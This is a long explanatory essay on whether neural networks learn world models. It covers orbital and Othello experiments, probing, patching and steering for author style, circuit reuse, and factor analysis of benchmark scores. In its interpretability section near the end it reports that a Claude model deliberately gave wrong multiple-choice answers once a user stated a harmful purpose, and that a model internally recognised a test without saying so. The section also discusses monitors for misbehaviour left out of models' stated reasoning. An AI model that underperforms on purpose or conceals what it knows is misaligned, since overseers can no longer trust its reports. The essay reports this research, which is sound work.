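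The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems accurately, with an R² (the share of the variation in position that its predictions accounted for) above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe that measures how similar answers are. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state, and compared it with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

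They also tested a particular quantity, the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

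Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. If those predictions were simply inaccurate, the search could fit a different odd formula to each sample. The formulas are therefore good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied several laws of its own. A second model, trained only on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, did no better.

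Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit of 450 points, with the force provided at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The test therefore measured whether the models would recognise that the law applied, which is harder than stating it.

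### Othello and a walk along a line

The other experiments used simpler worlds. In the "lattice" task, a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of two to five positions. In Othello, two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each. Their top prediction was legal every time on the five-position lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, but their probe scores were much weaker.

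| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

On the lattice, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. Vafa and colleagues say all the models did worse on Othello than on the lattice. In the table, this is true of the different-state score, but four of the five networks have a higher same-state score on Othello.

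The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by which moves were legal. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move doesn't need to distinguish them. The transformer's different-state score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five networks showed this gap in both worlds. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

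A transformer with random initial weights and no Othello training scored 0.708 on the probe's same-state measure and 0.843 on its different-state measure. Pretraining on Othello moves therefore barely changed the first score and lowered the second. But it also taught the network something useful about the board. The pretrained transformer correctly judged which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from scratch. Vafa and colleagues report that better probe scores generally went with better results on such tasks, so the pretrained transformer is an exception.

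A network can also contain information about the state without relying on it in a new task. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports reading the contents of each square from the internal activity of another Othello transformer with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The probe instead tests whether a model relies on the board when it has only a few examples of a new task.

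### How a transformer came to represent forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced part of the orbital model's failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's numbers had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate map of space, a model can't reliably work out distances, and the force depends on distance.

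Liu and colleagues measured how fast such a map forms in a simpler task, predicting waves in one dimension. With V bins and an amount of training data D, the error in the map (1 − R²) grew roughly in proportion to

V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, but too few make the predicted positions too coarse.

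Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem, because the input already contains the map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues argue that small errors build up because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In their first attempt, planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size tested.

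This model predicted orbits well and represented their shape almost perfectly, but it still represented forces only roughly. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained them by a force. Liu and colleagues call the model Keplerian because it appears to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it.

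The researchers then shortened the context window from 100 to 2, so the model could use only the last two positions. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's laws, provided the time between them is short, but too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, even when the position of the sun is known. With the short window, the model's internal activity represented forces almost perfectly.

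### Two ways to reach the same point

A circular orbit shows how both mechanisms can give the same prediction. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and a planet circles it at a distance of 1, in units where gravity gives the planet an acceleration of 1. We record the planet's position every 0.2 units of time, and the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).

A force-based model can repeat the last step and then add the effect of gravity, which is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time interval:

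(1, 0) + (0.020, 0.199) + 0.2² × (−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199).

A curve-fitting model can work out from the earlier positions that the orbit is a circle of radius 1 and that the planet moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) along it at each step. The next position is then

(cos 0.2, sin 0.2) = (0.980, 0.199).

The predictions agree to three decimal places, although only the first calculation uses a force. A test that scores only positions on ordinary orbits could not reliably distinguish the two calculations.

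A linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity (see the next section), did separate them. Liu and colleagues used it to look for the force and for the numbers that define an ellipse, and reported the highest R² from any layer.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

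An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, a hundred times the 0.1% left by an R² of 0.999. Lengthening the window moved the model gradually from one pattern to the other. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions, probably because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favoured the model that represented Newton's forces less well.

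Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this with how people predict a ball's flight without solving Newton's equations. On this view, a model that has learned Kepler's description has learned something true about the world, and a single task can't force it to learn Newton's laws. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where fitting an ellipse fails.

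### One set-up and its limits

The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is specific to their combination of bins, data and context length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers that did represent forces, so the failure does not show that transformers in general are unable to.

The reply is limited because Liu and colleagues also made the task easier. Their data had one planet at a time, a single time interval and a star whose mass never changed. With a fixed mass, the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, so the model never had to infer any mass. A window of two positions also builds in a fact about Newtonian mechanics that the researchers already knew. This is a much weaker hint than the law itself, but a scientist studying an unknown process might not know which hint to give.

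Liu and colleagues did not rerun the inductive bias probe on their models, so we don't know whether the model with the short window would use forces when learning a new task from a few examples. They speculate that a force-based model would predict better in conditions unlike its training data, but they did not test this. One test would be to nudge a planet halfway through its orbit. A model that used the last two positions should soon follow the new path, while one that fitted a single ellipse to a hundred positions should make errors because many of those positions came from the old path.

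Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, concluding that the fine-tuning in the original test overwrote the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbital experiment and tried to read the force from the model before any fine-tuning. These readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, but after full fine-tuning on forces, the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. The fine-tuning data included only one value for the star's mass, and training on them weakened the model's representation of speed and distance.

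Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, the frozen model predicted badly and the readout detected almost no trace of the target energy, but full fine-tuning still produced a respectable correlation of 0.71. The training had apparently taught the model the answer. The measures in bits are meant to distinguish such teaching from eliciting what a model already knows.

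The objection is strongest against the claim that the orbital model contained no information about forces. It is weaker against the inductive bias probe as Vafa and colleagues define it, because they set out to measure how a model adapts. If a model discards information about distance as soon as it is trained on a narrow dataset, that is part of how it adapts, and it matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model. The probe's results should be read as applying to a model together with a training procedure.

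A model's mistakes, like its successes, can fit more than one account of what it has learned. In a 2024 study, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but a map reconstructed from its output contained so many impossible streets that they judged it very far from the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports an accurate map in that model's internal activity, with nearly every intersection readable. Most of the illegal turns happened because the model lost track of its position on the map. It also had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, much as the Othello networks grouped boards.

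The opposite mismatch occurs in agents that learn an internal simulator and use it to control a machine. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three such systems on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents scored well although their simulators went wrong within a few steps. In one system, the parts that had learned to choose actions and judge outcomes were making up for the simulator's errors. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts and planned with the simulator alone, the scores of the version that worked from images dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

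### What a probe for an author's style would need

To run an inductive bias probe on an author's style, a tester would first need a stated rule that defines when two passages are in the same state and what the author does in each state. No such rule seems to exist for the whole style of any real author.

*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, treats a person's writing style as something hypothetical that researchers can only estimate from samples, much as a pollster estimates a population's average. The estimates usually rely on frequencies, especially of function words such as "the" and "of", but there is no agreed list of words to count. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that a classic study of the Federalist Papers used a list of 70 words, while other researchers use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their texts.

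Frequencies can identify an author without explaining how the author chooses words. Jamie Starbuck, for example, copied his wife's frequent use of semicolons but not the grammatical purposes she used them for. Topic can also affect the counts, and *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification* (2024) describes a persistent gap in understanding whether text classification succeeds because of style, theme or genre.

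A short rule would probably miss much of what makes an author recognisable. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate models on the works of eight authors. The models learned reliable patterns for five authors when trained on only the function words, and for three when trained on only parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb". Models trained on only the content words were worse at telling authors apart than models trained on the full text, so an author's style seems to be spread over several kinds of feature.

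A rule inferred from a text can be checked against a stated one if a language model wrote the text to known style instructions. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) uses texts of this kind, and acknowledges that human writing has no such ground truth. The invented styles proposed earlier for testing in-context learning would also supply a known rule, if the tester made the style depend on something in the story.

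Suppose an invented narrator uses short sentences when a character is lying and long ones otherwise. The two states are "lying" and "not lying". The tester would train a model on stories by this narrator until it could continue them convincingly, then build many small datasets that give each state a random label. After fine-tuning a copy of the model on each dataset, the tester would check whether each copy gave new passages the same label when they shared a state and different labels when they did not.

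The new passages would have to separate lying from whatever usually accompanies it. If most lies in the training stories occur in dialogue, a model could write convincing pages by shortening its sentences whenever anyone speaks. Passages with honest dialogue, or with lies told in letters, would reveal this. The tester would also need to probe a copy of the model that was not trained on the narrator's stories, because an ordinary language model may already distinguish lies from honest statements. Only a difference between the two results could be due to learning the narrator's style.

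For a real author, a tester could start with one habit that can be stated exactly. In *Bleak House*, for example, an unnamed narrator tells part of the story in the present tense, and Esther Summerson tells the rest mainly in the past tense. The state would be the narrator, and the rule would link each narrator to their usual tense. A good score would be evidence only about how a model handles that feature of that book, and the rest of Dickens's style would still lack a rule to test.

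## Evidence from inside the model

A model that shortens its sentences as the invented narrator does may be responding to lies or only to dialogue. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the difference in its internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They can also change those numbers while the model writes.

### Reading, moving and removing a style feature

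A tester can use a linear probe to check whether a layer carries a signal for "make the next sentence short". The tester runs the model on many of the narrator's passages, records the layer's activation values just before each sentence begins, and looks for a weighted sum of those values that separates short sentences from long ones.

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Say the activity averages (5, 1) before short sentences and (2, 5) before long ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A simple probe multiplies the activity by this direction, entry by entry, and adds the results:

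before a short sentence: 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2

before a long sentence: 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.8

If new passages separate in the same way, the layer contains information that predicts sentence length, but the model may not use it. The network also encodes a story's topic, punctuation and mood. If the lies mostly occur in tense scenes, the probe may be detecting tension while the model copies the rhythm of the last few lines.

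*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar confusion in a classifier that works on finished text. The classifier attributed abstracts to 203 AI researchers and was right for 53.2% of their real abstracts. It was also right for 31.0% of abstracts written by a model that was told what each paper was about but nothing about its author. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the topic alone was a strong clue.

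Activation patching moves activity from one run of the model to another. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in whether a character lies, then copies the layer's activity from the lying run into the honest one. Suppose the honest prompt normally leads to a short sentence 20% of the time, the lying prompt 80%, and the honest prompt with the patch 70%. The patch has then transferred

(70 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 83%

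of the effect. Unlike a probe, this shows that the activity influences the output. But the copied numbers include everything the layer registered about the lie, perhaps including the character's nervousness, so the tester still doesn't know which part shortened the sentences.

Ablation removes a component or a single direction. To remove the direction above, the tester subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it:

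(5, 1) − 2.2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3.68, 2.76)

(2, 5) + 2.8 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3.68, 2.76)

The short and long cases now have the same average at this layer. If the model stops shortening its sentences for lies, it was relying on that direction. If it still shortens them, another layer may carry the same signal.

Steering adds the direction instead:

new activity = old activity + α × (3, −4).

The number α sets the steering strength, and α = 1 turns (2, 5) into (5, 1). Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to produce the style, and steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce it. Any large change to a layer can disturb the output, so the tester should repeat both tests with random directions of the same size.

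### Directions for style and persona

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) compared two ways of finding a style direction. One trains a list of numbers until adding it to the model's activity makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and the other averages the activity that texts in the style produce. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which are the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it does not. Developers can add or subtract them, or use them to monitor whether fine-tuning has shifted a model's character. *PERSONA* (2026) extracts ten such vectors, one for each end of five personality traits, such as "dependable" and "careless".

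A direction for carelessness could help a model imitate thousands of people, so it belongs to the general substrate. An individual author's style is harder to reduce to one direction. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) divided style into seven aspects, including tone, syntax and figurative language. For each aspect, a model paraphrased a sample of the author's writing to give it the opposite quality, for example by making figurative language literal. Subtracting the activity produced by the paraphrase from the activity produced by the author's writing gave a direction for that aspect.

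The directions for one author shared a large component but also had smaller ones that opposed one another. A plain average partly cancelled the smaller components, so Tran and colleagues gave more weight to components that were large and consistent across aspects. They also raised the steering strength for each text until the output began to repeat itself or failed to end, then reduced it. With Qwen3-4B, this gave higher LUAR similarity to the target author than any other method they tested, on all three datasets. Asking a model to imitate the sample also produced high style scores, but largely by copying the sample's wording.

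The shared part may not be specific to the author. Each subtraction compares the author's style with paraphrases by the same model, so the result may include a generic shift from that chatbot's voice to human prose. Researchers could help measure this shift by applying one author's direction to a request for another author, or by subtracting the average direction for many authors.

Popp and colleagues faced the same problem. They took the model's activity on an author's real abstract and subtracted its activity on a neutral version written by the model itself, Qwen3-4B. This kept the topic constant but did not remove any difference between human and machine writing. Their attribution test partly addresses this, because a generic shift towards human prose would not usually point to one of 203 people.

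They also trained a separate network to predict a steering direction from three of an author's abstracts. The predicted directions were nearly at right angles to the calculated ones (cosine similarity close to 0), yet steering with either set worked about equally well for imitating authors. Finding a direction that produces an author's style therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

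Another network predicted small sets of added weights, again from three abstracts. Of the six methods tested, it best balanced style and quality, including for authors absent from its training. Qwen3-4B itself may have seen those authors' abstracts in pretraining, however. If styles vary along shared dimensions, we would expect a single network to be able to predict weights for new authors.

### Double dissociation between two authors

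Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to argue that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. If one patient has lost the first ability but kept the second, the first may be easier to damage. Another patient with the reverse pattern rules out that explanation.

In a model, the equivalent would be a component X whose removal harms imitation of author A but not B, and a component Y whose removal does the reverse. The scores in the table are invented.

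| Part removed | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.72 | 12.0 |
| X | 0.50 | 0.70 | 12.4 |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.51 | 12.3 |
| Random parts of the same size | 0.68 | 0.70 | 12.4 |
| W | 0.50 | 0.51 | 12.5 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.50 | 21.0 |

Removing X, a set of model parts, lowers similarity to author A by 0.20 and to author B by 0.02. Removing the same number of random parts of the same type lowers similarity to each author by 0.02, so removing X does no particular harm to the imitation of B. Removing Y particularly harms the imitation of B but not of A.

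Removing W or Z harms both imitations about equally, so a tester who measured only similarity to the two authors could not tell W from Z. Removing W hardly changes perplexity, so W may be machinery for imitating authors in general. Removing Z nearly doubles perplexity, so the model has become worse at language as a whole and we learn little about imitation.

Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that the model has a component for each author. X might handle dialogue and Y long sentences, and one author might use more dialogue while the other uses more long sentences. To check, the tester could add a third author who writes as much dialogue as A but otherwise has little in common with A. If removing X also harms the model's imitation of the third author, X probably handles dialogue.

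Researchers have begun to borrow methods from the study of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging attention components produces a different profile of symptoms from damaging feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. The symptoms also occur in people with aphasia, but they combine very differently in the models. This is evidence of specialisation by type of component, but it doesn't show whether any component is specialised for imitating a particular target.

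A lesion may also work only on the task that researchers used to find it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal would reproduce a chosen pattern of impairment, searching separately on a task about Cinderella and a task about a sandwich. This produced nine pairs of lesions, each pair having one lesion from each task and the same target pattern. The lesions in a pair often shared heads, but only one of the 18 lesions reproduced its target pattern on both tasks. A tester studying the imitation of authors should therefore find X with one set of prompts and measure the harm with prompts of a different kind.

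Comparing the model's activity for A and B can't replace testing what happens when the model is damaged. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) makes this point about studies that match models' activity to brain recordings. Such studies can show that representations are similar, but not whether two stages of processing are separable.

### Circuits that several tasks share

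A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together cause a behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks with no obvious linguistic overlap shared around 78% of the attention heads in their circuits. This could mean that the model solves both tasks by the same method, or that every task needs those heads, whatever method it uses.

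Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested these explanations on five models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its examples. They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured

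specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit.

They did this for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for individual neurons in feed-forward blocks. Each cell gives effect estimates from two methods.

| Measure | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
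| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Removing a circuit of whole components that belonged to another task harmed performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Removing neurons had much more task-specific effects, but different examples of the same task mostly relied on different neurons. If imitation works in the same way, a tester who removes whole attention heads may damage the imitation of every author, while one who removes neurons may find a set that matters for imitating one author on some pages but not on others. Anyone who claims that a skill is specialised therefore has to state the size of the parts they removed.

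In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker that begins every text. These 17 components look more like general-purpose parts of the model than a method that addition and science questions share.

Addition was the exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. So the models had some specialised parts, though even these were not entirely separate.

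The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a tester used a different method for each author, finding different circuits for authors A and B would be weak evidence that the model uses different circuits to imitate them.

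Researchers can also look for a skill by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If the model was fine-tuned on Dickens, they can restore the original weights in one part and see whether the imitation gets worse, or copy that part's new weights into the original model and see whether the imitation improves. But a small change that works doesn't necessarily show where the skill is. The few randomly chosen weights that Donoway and colleagues trained probably acted on abilities stored elsewhere. Popp and colleagues got better results by adding weights only in the model's middle layers, which shows where a change in style is effective, but the model may store the style elsewhere.

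Li and Subramani also cite earlier evidence that finding the components behind a fact does not reliably show where to edit it. Similarly, disabling the components behind an imitation of one living author could damage the model's imitation of other authors, or its other writing.

### One picture, two kinds of network

Networks with very different internal organisation can produce the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents for the next generation. A small neural network produced each image, taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the skull network to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the usual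 method.

The evolved and trained networks produced skull pictures that looked identical. Because each network's input is a position, every neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture, and these pictures differed greatly between the two networks. The evolved network represented the skull's left-right symmetry from its early layers. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetric only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

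Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it splits one idea into separate pieces, and "entangled" because unrelated features interfere with one another. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This is thin evidence about the model's internal organisation, since a single method of addition could also fail on some wordings.

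Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once. This is evidence against the possibility that the network's features are orderly but spread across several neurons. It is harder to judge how far the result extends beyond drawings. The network only had to draw one skull, so its training did not reward a reusable representation of symmetry, whereas a language model has to write about many subjects with the same weights.

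Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce better organisation under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others and retrained what was left. This cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and clearer, more symmetric features emerged. Three standard ways of removing weights did not have this effect when they removed the same number. The number of layers at which the method worked best differed from picture to picture.

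In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the skull paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and a second to compress the first one's internal activity. They rewarded the first network both for doing its task and for being easy to compress. In a picture of a butterfly, this produced visibly more regular features. They also tested the method on a transformer learning a form of division that keeps only remainders, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With this reward, the transformer needed about 12 times fewer training steps to solve new problems. That figure excludes the work of training the second network, but the result suggests that internal organisation can affect how a system learns.

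Human selection may not be essential. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that when AI models chose the parents in a new version of Picbreeder, a skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but not divided neatly enough to have separate features for opening the mouth or eyes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of ordinary networks, finding that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. This can be true even if Li and Subramani are right that different examples of a task rely on different neurons, because a neuron can have a clear role while the combination needed for the task varies between examples.

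Two models with the same score for imitating Dickens could therefore control sentence length differently. One might use the same feature for every writer, while the other uses a separate mechanism for each, and this difference would matter when they imitate a new author. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. One way to distinguish them would be to find a direction that steers sentence length while each model imitates Dickens, then test whether the same direction works while it imitates Austen.

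### How much of a model researchers can read

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, a method for following the steps a model takes in responding to a single prompt, and used it on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later that year, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why the same model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user stated a harmful purpose. Stating such a purpose lowered its accuracy on 129 questions from 100% to 48.1%, and suppressing one internal feature linked to refusal raised it to 93%. The model still had the knowledge it needed, which researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

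Explaining one response falls far short of explaining the whole model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe one obstacle in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Models pack more features into each layer than it has room to keep separate, so the weights can appear to connect features that never interact in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many apparent connections went unused across millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights directly might conclude that a feature for Victorian vocabulary controls one for cooking, although the two are never active together.

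Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Full explanations have proved difficult, and developers need to catch misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

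Translating internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction means that the description carries more information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and they confirmed these findings in other ways.

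Tools that turn a model's activity into text are trained to reconstruct that activity accurately, and the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. According to Lindsey, these tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. If such a tool described a model's activity as "imitating Dickens", a tester would still have to patch or remove that activity and see whether the prose changed, then repeat the test with Austen.

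## Separating general from specific abilities across many tests

Researchers need a model's weights to patch or remove parts of it, and the companies behind the strongest models rarely release those weights. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, are much easier to get. If the models that imitate Dickens best also imitate Austen best, but are no better than other models at maths, that is some evidence of an ability to imitate authors in general. Psychologists developed factor analysis to find such patterns in people's test scores, and AI researchers now use it on language models' scores.

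### A score in three parts

One common kind of factor analysis divides a model's score on a test into a general part, a part shared by a group of similar tests, and error:

score = test average + a × G + b × S + error.

G is the model's general ability and S is its extra ability on that group of tests. Both are 0 for an average model. The weights a and b measure how much each ability matters on the test.

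Here are invented scores for two models on three ordinary tests and two imitation tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Facts | Imitating Dickens | Imitating Austen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 71 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| Q | 49 | 51 | 50 | 61 | 59 |

Suppose every test has an average of 50 and both weights are 10. P averages 70 on the ordinary tests, so its G is 2, and we would expect it to average 50 + 10 × 2 = 70 on the imitation tests. It does, so its S is 0. Q averages 50 on the ordinary tests and 60 on the imitation tests, so its G is 0 and its S is 1. P is the better imitator, but only Q does better on imitation than its other scores predict.

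The error term can hide a specific skill. If Q had scored 70 for Dickens and 50 for Austen, its imitation average would still be 60, and the analysis would treat the difference between the two scores as error, even though it might reflect a skill specific to Dickens. To distinguish skill from luck, a tester needs at least two separate Dickens tests, because a real skill should raise both scores and a lucky result would raise only one.

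Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted six possible structures to results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They preferred the three-part structure above, known as a bifactor model, because it balanced accuracy and simplicity. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 1.05-unit rise in the general factor but a 0.08-unit fall in the factor specific to following instructions. Models with instruction training scored 1.82 units higher on that factor. A group of tests can therefore measure something that increases with instruction training but not with model size.

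However, the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the groups correspond to real abilities.

### Why scores rise together

Factors describe how models differ, and a correlation between two tests doesn't show that models use the same mechanism for both. If wealthy parents pay for both piano and tennis lessons, children who play the piano well tend to play tennis well too, although the skills have little in common. A developer with more money can likewise train a larger model on more novels and more maths problems.

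Every model could also have the same machinery for imitating authors without an imitation factor appearing. If the machinery worked equally well in all of them, their scores would differ only by error.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses principal component analysis to examine both general and model-specific patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

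In the same analysis, Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

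In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that the pattern had continued in recent models, though the maths gap might be narrowing. The maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. But it mentions some evidence of flexible ability, such as AI systems building large programs nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones.

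The choice of models can also inflate correlations. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

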